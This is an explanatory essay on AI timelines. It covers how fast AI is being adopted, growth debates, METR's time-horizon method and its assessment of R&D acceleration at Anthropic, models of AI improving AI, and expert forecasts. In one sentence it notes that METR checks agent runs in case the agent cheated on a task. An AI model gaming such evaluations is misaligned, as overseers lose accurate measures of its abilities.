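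According to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of a study by the economist Paul David, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central generating stations opened. Their share reached half about forty years after the electrical age began.

Research on individual factories complicates the parallel with AI. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) compares factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 and finds large gains for those that electrified. Many others held back, and the study points to finance and infrastructure as barriers. These barriers are much lower for a company that wants to use AI, since it already has computers and can pay by the month. AI should therefore spread faster than electricity did if money and power lines caused much of the forty-year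 delay, but the delay could be just as long if it came from reorganizing the work.

Later history suggests that the delays are getting shorter. An IMF article (2025) calls the productivity gains from computing "historically unprecedented in their speed and magnitude" compared with the early impact of steam, and concludes that society has become better at exploiting new technologies. The electrification example is good evidence that a useful technology can take decades to pay off, but it only weakly supports the claim that AI will take forty years.

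### The argument in July 2026

Narayanan updated the case in a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) maintains that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity," such as AI that improves itself. He also presented new evidence about why companies use agents less than they could.

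People who doubt that it would most often cite reliability, which accuracy scores don't measure. An agent that is 70% accurate might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or it might have a 70% chance on each attempt at any task. If each agent tries every task five times, the first gets all five attempts right on 70% of tasks, and the second on only 17%. A company could safely give the first agent the tasks it handles well, but it would have to check everything the second one did.

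Narayanan's team measured this kind of consistency, how well agents coped with small changes, whether they could tell when they had failed, and how much damage their failures did. It tested models from three leading companies, spanning about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. These measurements predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the gap may have narrowed.

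He also explained why faster coding hasn't made software engineers redundant. Engineers also decide what to build, then test, deliver and maintain it, and he estimates that writing and debugging code were only about a third of the job. If AI makes that third alone ten times faster, the whole job takes 2/3 + 1/30 = 70% of the original time, so an engineer gets about 1.4 times as much done. Even instant coding would only raise this to 1.5. This is consistent with the eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic, because useful software doesn't increase in proportion to the amount of code. But the calculation holds only if AI doesn't help with the other two thirds. That looks less likely with each generation of models, because computers can partly check testing and maintenance work too.

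When work gets cheaper, demand for it can also grow. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers grew. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, but there are more radiologists now than there were then. Narayanan says AI translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago and that the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. However, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay listed translators, along with copywriters, among the few occupations that had already lost a substantial number of jobs. Narayanan doesn't explain the change, and his argument would be better without the translation example until someone reconciles the two accounts.

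### Would growth stay at 2%?

In his October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy said that even AGI would leave economic growth at about 2% a year. He had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in GDP figures and couldn't find one, because each had spread so gradually. He sees AI as a continuation of centuries of automation and expects it to sustain 2% growth, as earlier inventions did.

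Patel replied that AGI would be different "because it's labor itself." A better tool makes existing workers more productive, whereas an AGI would be an additional worker that a company could copy as many times as its chips allowed. He compared it to adding billions of people to the world, and pointed out that Hong Kong and Shenzhen had grown by more than 10% a year for decades when they had plenty of talented people and not much capital. He had in mind growth of about 20% a year, which would double an economy in less than four years, compared with 35 years at 2%.

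Karpathy answered that computers and self-driving cars already do work that people once did, yet growth hasn't changed. He thought Patel was imagining "God in a box," whereas he expected a real system to succeed at some tasks, fail at others and enter society gradually.

Much of this disagreement depends on what happens to work that can't be done from home. The middle of Karpathy's range for work that can be done from home is 15% of the economy. If AI did all of that work for free, and the people who used to do it moved into other jobs and were just as productive there, the remaining 85% of the economy would have all the workers. Output would rise by a factor of 1/0.85, or about 18%. Spread over ten years, that would add about 1.6 percentage points to annual growth, which would then fall back to 2%. Most economists would call that a boom, but it is far less than Patel expects.

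For growth to reach 20%, the AI workers would also have to invent things that made everyone else much more productive, probably including robots, and companies would have to build those things quickly. Patel thinks both would happen. He noted that growth had risen tenfold once before, from about 0.2% to 2% a year during the Industrial Revolution, though Karpathy distrusted the older records. Two centuries of steady growth can't settle the question, because people supplied the labor throughout. Hong Kong and Shenzhen are also imperfect precedents, because they were catching up with richer places and could import existing machines and methods, while an economy at the frontier would have to invent its own.

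### Programmers with and without AI

The best-known trial of AI at work supports Narayanan's distinction between what a model can do and how much it helps. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study by the evaluation group METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to work on 246 tasks in large software projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmers could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

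The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but it increased that time by 19%. Afterward, they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. At these rates, a job that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, and the programmer thought it had taken 48.

This trial was small, its programmers had little to learn from a model about their own code, and the models are now far out of date. METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. It had 57 programmers and paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial, according to *AI coding tools and productivity*. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits were about 4% faster. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

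METR itself considers these results unreliable. A growing number of programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably makes AI look less helpful than it is (METR, 2026). For example, if a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and not speed up the rest, AI would save 25% of the total time. But if the programmer keeps four of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, to be sure of having AI for them, the saving on the remaining six is only 8%.

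*METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrects people who shared the 18% figure online as proof that AI now makes programmers more productive. METR thinks programmers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more, as quoted in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*.

*93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* cites three surveys that put the share of developers using AI at between 90% and 93%. One of them covered 121,000 developers at more than 450 companies and counted anyone who used the tools at least monthly. Such fast adoption counts against the idea that people always need decades to change their habits, but it doesn't show that developers gain much from the tools. The programmers in the first trial were sure they were working faster when they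 were working more slowly, so a programmer's reluctance to give up AI is poor evidence of how much time it saves.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index*, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests whether an AI agent can do a whole paid project by itself. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, including architectural drawings, video editing, product design and data analysis. The agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer did, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

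In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had a pass rate of 41.3% at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each passed about 21%. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Because the tasks were work that people had paid for, it is harder to dismiss this progress as models getting better at taking tests.

A rise like this could also lead to sudden adoption. Suppose a freelancer charges $600, an AI attempt costs $20, and checking the result costs the client $60. If the client tries AI first and hires the freelancer whenever it fails, the average cost is $80 plus $600 times the failure rate. At a 2.5% success rate, the average is $665, more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3%, it is about $432, a saving of 28%. The client breaks even at a success rate of about 13%, which the leading agents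 passed within a year. These prices are illustrative, but any client with a human to fall back on has some break-even point, and steady progress can carry a model past many clients' break-even points at about the same time.

The index measures only what agents can do, since the projects come with a complete brief and every file the worker needs. An employee usually has to find out what the client wants, and often relies on knowledge that nobody at the company has written down. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such obstacles to cause most of the delay. Their theory would be hard to defend if agents kept improving on the index and businesses then replaced freelancers on a large scale within a year or two.

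### Use, jobs and revenue

Adoption outside programming has grown more slowly. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming repeated their August 2024 survey a year later and found that about 55% of American adults were using generative AI. Its use accounted for 5.7% of work hours, which is well above the range they estimated in 2024 but still only a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. The *guide to understanding AI as normal technology* reports that the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

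Employment figures mostly show little change. AI Signal (2026), a newsletter, reported in May that the Yale Budget Lab had found no major shifts in the jobs most exposed to AI. In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours through 2024. Users did report saving about 3% of their time.

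But the averages may hide losses among people starting out. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other workers since late 2022, while older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. The comparison accounts for shocks that hit a whole company at once, but it isn't an experiment, and companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic. If AI is the cause, some employers reacted within three years, much faster than factory owners did to electricity. Narayanan attributes the layoffs he has examined to financial pressure and says companies found it convenient to blame AI. That may be true of announced layoffs, but it doesn't explain why companies would hire fewer young people in these jobs.

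AI companies' revenue is the clearest evidence of fast adoption, because customers have to think a product is worth paying for. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that annualized revenue, meaning recent monthly revenue projected over a year, had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2023. Anthropic put its own at $14 billion in February 2026. Together that is $34 billion, or about 0.1% of US GDP, and many of the customers are abroad. Tripling sales every year is extraordinary, but such growth can continue for some time before it shows up in national statistics.

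The money also came from a narrow range of work. Patel remarked in October 2025 that, apart from ordinary chat, most of what companies earned from selling access to their models came from coding. He found this odd for a technology that was supposed to be general. If AGI were close, he would have expected accountants and consultants to hand over their tasks at a similar rate.

### AGI could come first

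Slow adoption is compatible with AGI arriving soon, as Narayanan and Kapoor have said. In their guide, they complain about readers who came to favor their view because GPT-5 disappointed them in August 2025. Their theory predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against it. In his keynote, Narayanan agreed with one version of the claim that AGI is already here. He thinks existing models could transform the economy without further improvement, but he expects removing the obstacles to take a couple of decades.

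Some people who expect AGI soon agree with Narayanan that adoption has been slow so far. Daniel Kokotajlo is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. When he debated Narayanan on the Limitless Podcast in June 2025, he said that adoption was slow, at about the speed he had predicted. We therefore can't judge from the current pace of adoption which of them is right. The critical essay *AI is not normal technology* similarly argues that gradual effects at first don't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Its author still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labor market in 2035.

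The two questions would be linked if AI needed wide use to improve. *Lab vs. Life* reads the original essay as claiming that each advance must wait until companies have deployed the previous one. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* similarly argues that a system can only get good at solving real problems by working on them one after another in the real world. On that view, slow adoption would delay AGI as well as its effects. This is plausible for nursing or management but less so for mathematics, where Claude found the core of Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm with no human input. A company can also generate plenty of practice for its models in mathematics and programming without waiting for customers.

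Programming matters most here because it could lead to AI that builds better AI, the exception Narayanan allows. According to a footnote in the guide, the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if that happens. By July 2026 he took the possibility seriously but argued that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. New medicines, for example, would still need clinical trials, which can involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* likewise predicts that the obstacles to deployment will remain however quickly the models improve.

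That is convincing about medicine and other fields where the law or the physical world limits the speed of change, but less convincing about companies that are slow because their employees haven't yet worked out how to use AI. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, which took decades, but an AGI could do much of the equivalent work itself. Patel compared it to an experienced immigrant, who doesn't wait for someone to plan how to fit them into the economy and may simply start a company. Such a company would have no old procedures to replace, and its established competitors might have to reorganize much faster than factory owners did.

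## What is the case that AGI is near, and how do skeptics answer it?

People who expect AGI soon mostly point to a trend in AI progress and predict that it will speed up. Since 2019, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete has grown exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo predicts that progress will become much faster once AI does most AI research, and he expects superintelligence in 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives even odds of full automation by 2040. But when Patel hosted both men in November 2026 for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029.

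### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an agent's ability as a length of time. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. These professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, it counts as a four-hour task.

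Each agent then attempts every task six times, and METR's staff check suspicious runs in case the agent cheated. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the probability of success, *p*, on a task that takes a human *t* hours:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which (*t*/*h*)ᵏ equals one quarter.

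Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons, 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, imply that *k* is about 0.58. This shallow curve predicts that the model would succeed 21% of the time on tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon, but would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one properly would require many more very short tasks.

The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the 50% and 80% horizons aren't independent measurements. METR (2026) warns that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent gets better at long tasks. The new successes make the fitted curve shallower, which lowers the estimated success rate on short tasks even if the agent does them as well as before.

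A time horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work unattended. The people METR hires also start each task with no background on it, as a new freelancer would. An employee who already knows the project would be faster, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what that employee does in a day.

### Why the newest estimates are so uncertain

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

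The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks that the model couldn't do. To find the point where an agent fails half the time, the researchers need plenty of failures on both sides of it. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Different results on a few of the hardest tasks would have moved the curve a long way.

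The human times are also least certain for these tasks. METR (2026) had 228 tasks in its January update, 31 of which took eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of those 31. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it began warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on this set of tasks.

Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more trustworthy than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the calculation treats uncertain human times and failed human attempts, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if METR's testers were unusually slow or fast.

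The other reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, but that beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth in earlier years may have come from models crossing this easy range, which Opus 4.6 has far exceeded.

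### Extending the trend

A horizon that starts at *H* hours and doubles every *d* months will be *H* × 2^(*m*/*d*) hours after *m* months. The table starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and compares METR's original doubling time with a faster one of four months. The faster rate is slightly cautious, since *METR Time Horizons* takes the January update to imply growth of about ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

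| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in December 2026 | 32 hours | 68 hours |
| Reaches a working month (167 hours) | Spring 2028 | May 2027 |
| Reaches a working year (2,000 hours) | Mid-2030 | Summer 2028 |

Starting from the low end of Cotra's interval instead of 12 hours would make the dates in the right-hand column about five months later, and starting from the high end would make them about ten months earlier. The choice of doubling time makes a bigger difference, almost two years by the last row. In January, Cotra predicted that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. By March, she guessed that it would be over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

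*METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect slower growth. Companies once used little of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount very quickly. A company that raises the share from 1% to 50% gets a fiftyfold increase without adding chips, but it can't repeat that increase. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing power.

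It is also unclear what length of task would amount to AGI. Cotra points out that people divide year-long projects into pieces that take days or weeks, so agents that reliably did 80-hour tasks might be able to run a project of any size, with some managing the others. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough for workers who never see the whole might itself take two months.

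Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, had used time horizons to forecast when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, but it switched to other methods in August 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew which horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite horizon does. They preferred to estimate directly how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

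### A model of AI improving AI

AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments. If this produces better models, and those models are better at research, progress could keep accelerating. In the strongest version of this scenario, which Erdil calls a software-only singularity, progress accelerates without more chips or outside data, and ten years of progress might happen in six months.

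Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, analyze whether such a loop could sustain itself. A simple model of this kind starts with the quality of AI software, *A*, meaning how much useful work a company gets from a given number of chips. If *L* is the amount of research labor and *c* is a constant, then

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*^λ / *A*^β

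The exponent λ is usually below 1, because doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output when some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better.

While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as the company can hire. If AI does it, software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), and progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

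Suppose AI does all the research, the first doubling of *A* takes six months, and λ is 0.6. If β is 0.3, each doubling takes 19% less time than the one before, so the next three take 4.9, 4.0 and 3.2 months. By this formula, *A* would become infinite after 32 months, so something the model leaves out would have to stop it. If β is 0.9, progress slows down, and the next three doublings take 7.4, 9.1 and 11.2 months.

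Researchers can estimate λ/β from history. In a field that has grown steadily, the ratio equals the growth rate of the software's quality divided by the growth rate of research labor. If quality doubled every year while the number of researchers doubled every two years, the ratio would be 2. In a 2025 study for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. Because the range includes values above and below 1, it leaves open whether the loop would accelerate.

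The estimates may also be too high, because researchers' computing power grew along with their numbers. Suppose useful research depends on labor and on chips for experiments, with labor contributing a share *s*, so that *L*^λ becomes *L*^(*s*λ). With a fixed supply of chips, progress then accelerates only if *s* × λ/β is above 1. If λ/β is 1.2, *s* would have to be more than 83%. Eth and Davidson also consider the time it takes to train each new model, since even a brilliant researcher has to wait for training to finish.

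Companies keep adding more and newer chips, so progress can continue even if software can't improve itself. But if research needs many large experiments, AI progress can't accelerate for long unless chip production accelerates too, and chip factories take years to build.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR investigated how far such a loop had started at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

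The pace of AI progress is measured largely by points gained on an index that combines many benchmarks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range for the current pace as about 1.3 to 3 times that of March 2024 to October 2025. The unreleased models make it hard to defend the view that the trend had one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and was otherwise unchanged, though Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at public models could see it that way. Most people, including METR's own team, had expected slower progress.

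The result depends a good deal on the method. According to Lorica, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times when it analyzed the benchmarks differently, and the estimate was 1.4 times when it included models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other AI developers. Mowshowitz takes the redactions to mean that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

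Even if the pace has doubled, we don't know whether λ exceeds β. With λ at 0.6, AI that multiplied the company's research labor by 3.2 would double the growth rate immediately, whatever β is. After AI had taken over all the research, progress would keep accelerating if β is low, but the extra speed would fade if β is high. While a company is still handing work over to AI, its research labor grows rapidly in either case, so it is hard to tell whether β is low or high.

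### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past, which is 80% of a doubling on a ratio scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

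All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They reached the date for the AI researcher by several methods:

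| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speedup per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match a 1.7-fold speedup now | February 2027 (median) |

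This agreement is less impressive than it looks because the methods share much of their evidence. Several depend on METR's estimate for one company, and others rely on reports from employees or Anthropic. The paper acknowledges that self-reports may be too optimistic, as they were in METR's 2025 trial with programmers. If we start from METR's estimate of 1.4 times instead of 2, the same 80% calculation gives an AI speedup of only 1.3 times.

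The earliest date also comes from a model that had just failed badly. The authors kept only the runs that match the new estimate. These runs were very unlikely under their model, and most involve unusually fast automation. This selection is reasonable if the model is sound and only its settings were wrong, but it could be misleading if the model leaves out something important. The authors looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusions, and they published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They also lacked the evidence Anthropic had redacted.

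### Is AI research like mathematics?

Patel had pressed Karpathy on why AI researchers found AI so unhelpful in 2025. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030. He cites figures from AI companies as well as METR. Among OpenAI's researchers, agent use by the heaviest tenth of AI users rose from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Narayanan, who expects people to remain the bottleneck, notes that the share of work at the highest level of automation is still zero.

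Patel's main argument compares AI research with mathematics. Toby Ord has argued that AI can prove theorems but that there is little evidence it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters much less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so proofs are only part of what they are after. An AI company mainly wants a better training method, and it can find one by trying many ideas and measuring the results. Patel says much of the progress in deep learning has needed little new theory.

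METR's latest results, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), test the analogy. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the resulting tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

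Designing tests is part of AI research, so this is a gap in Patel's case. He could reply that a company doesn't need new tests to make training cheaper, because it can measure the cost directly. This is true of many experiments, but somebody has to decide which results on small models will hold on large ones, and a mistake can waste months of computing power. The research group Epoch AI found a similar division in its data. Progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems without outside tools, though it had too little early data to be sure.

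### Benchmark hours and office minutes

The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a different objection. In September he had argued against an intelligence explosion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), which discusses recursive self-improvement. Two months later, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's benchmark with data that OpenAI and Google had released about work inside their companies. For the same models, the benchmark-based 80% horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. By his reconstruction, the best models in September should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. He puts this at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies an OpenAI estimate of about 12 minutes.

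He thinks the difference arises because benchmark designers choose tasks that a computer can score, while real work is messier. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and has found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Naam also says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If so, the gap is widening, which is a bigger problem for the forecasts than a constant gap.

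But tasks that no one could do can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of the jobs employees give an agent are impossible or make no sense. The agent then has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the curve for Opus 4.5, that alone would cut the 80% horizon from 27 minutes to 2.5 minutes. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the companies whose data he used. The best way to settle the question would be to give people the same jobs and see how often they succeed.

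Naam's evidence is strongest against claims that AI can now replace an employee for days at a time. It is weaker against the feedback argument, because an agent that often fails can still speed up research if its successes are easy to recognize and it costs little to run.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Erdil told Patel that he disagreed with Kokotajlo mainly about the software-only singularity. For it to happen, better software would have to keep producing still better software through many orders of magnitude before the process ran out. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence that this will happen, and puts the chance at 10% to 20% over the next three years. METR's result gives him little reason to abandon this view, since a doubling of pace could be either the start of such a process or a temporary boost.

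Kokotajlo replied that companies are getting close to fully automating AI research. He thinks this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. After that he expects progress to accelerate, probably by a lot, but he is less certain about how much. He also expects automated researchers to fix many of current AI's weaknesses fairly quickly, including its need for so much data.

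That last point challenges most of the skeptics. Karpathy and Sutskever treat continual learning and better generalization as research problems that will take people years to solve. If AI can do the research, the number of unsolved problems is a much weaker guide to how long AGI will take. A skeptic can answer that some of the problems need more than ideas. If LeCun and Sutton are right, a system has to learn from the physical world or from the consequences of its own actions, and smarter researchers don't make robots and experiments run faster. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore stronger for AI that does intellectual work than for AI that does everything.

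Erdil's 20% chance before 2029 works out to about 10% a year. Reaching even odds by 2040 from there requires only about 4% a year. This comparison is rough because the forecasts are for different events, and surpassing human experts isn't the same as full automation. He seems to think that if the feedback loop is going to take off, it may well do so soon, and that otherwise AI will have to advance by slower means.

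Neither Kokotajlo nor Erdil thinks the gap between 20% and more than 50% is very important for what governments should do now. Both say the world needs a plan for AI this powerful and doesn't have one. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that year to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

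## How have the forecasts of skeptics and optimists fared?

Most people who made dated forecasts about AI in the past two years underestimated its progress, especially in mathematics and sales. The heads of AI companies, by contrast, usually promised things sooner than they arrived. Gary Marcus was right that AGI would not arrive in 2025 but badly wrong about mathematics. These records are some evidence of who understands the pace of AI, but much weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive.

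### What researchers told surveys

In the largest surveys, AI researchers estimate when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022, the median researcher gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 published researchers in October 2023 and found a median of 2047. That date moved 13 years earlier in about one year, during which ChatGPT came out.

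The wording of the question made an even bigger difference. When the survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the median forecast was 2116, which is 69 years later. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see why automating them all should take so much longer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the gap as a framing effect and warns that such surveys may also attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about the field.

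On mathematics, at least, the researchers weren't optimistic enough. A survey of more than 1,000 of them in December 2024 asked when AI would solve an important unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. The median was 28 years too late, and it took less than two years to find out. (Todd wrote in October that validating the first result could take years, but a computer has checked both proofs.)

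The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, known as LEAP, came closer. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports that the panel gave a 20% chance for 2030.

Skeptics more often cite a survey from AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers, in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Van der Weij points out that 67% of the 475 respondents were academics and 19% were from companies. Nobody can score this answer yet, because the question had no date. It also didn't specify which approaches counted as current in early 2025. Respondents who meant larger pre-training runs can say that companies have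 since had to add a great deal of reinforcement learning, but if they meant neural networks in general, the result isn't known yet.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes LEAP's survey from April and May 2026, the newest to give dates for AGI. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

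People usually quote the 2050 figure without the 80%. Combining the two gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This calculation treats the median answers as if one person had given them all. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave the same 80% and a median of 2047.

The survey also asked the experts to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and their median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 3.1 hours, already close to the median forecast for the end of the year. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Reaching that from 1.5 hours would mean doubling about every 20 months, whereas horizons had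 been doubling every seven months or faster. That slowdown had not started, though the experts may have had reasons to expect it.

In a more recent survey, from November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, according to Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

### Benchmarks and revenue

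Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. He has since reviewed his own and other people's forecasts, and now thinks he was too cautious.

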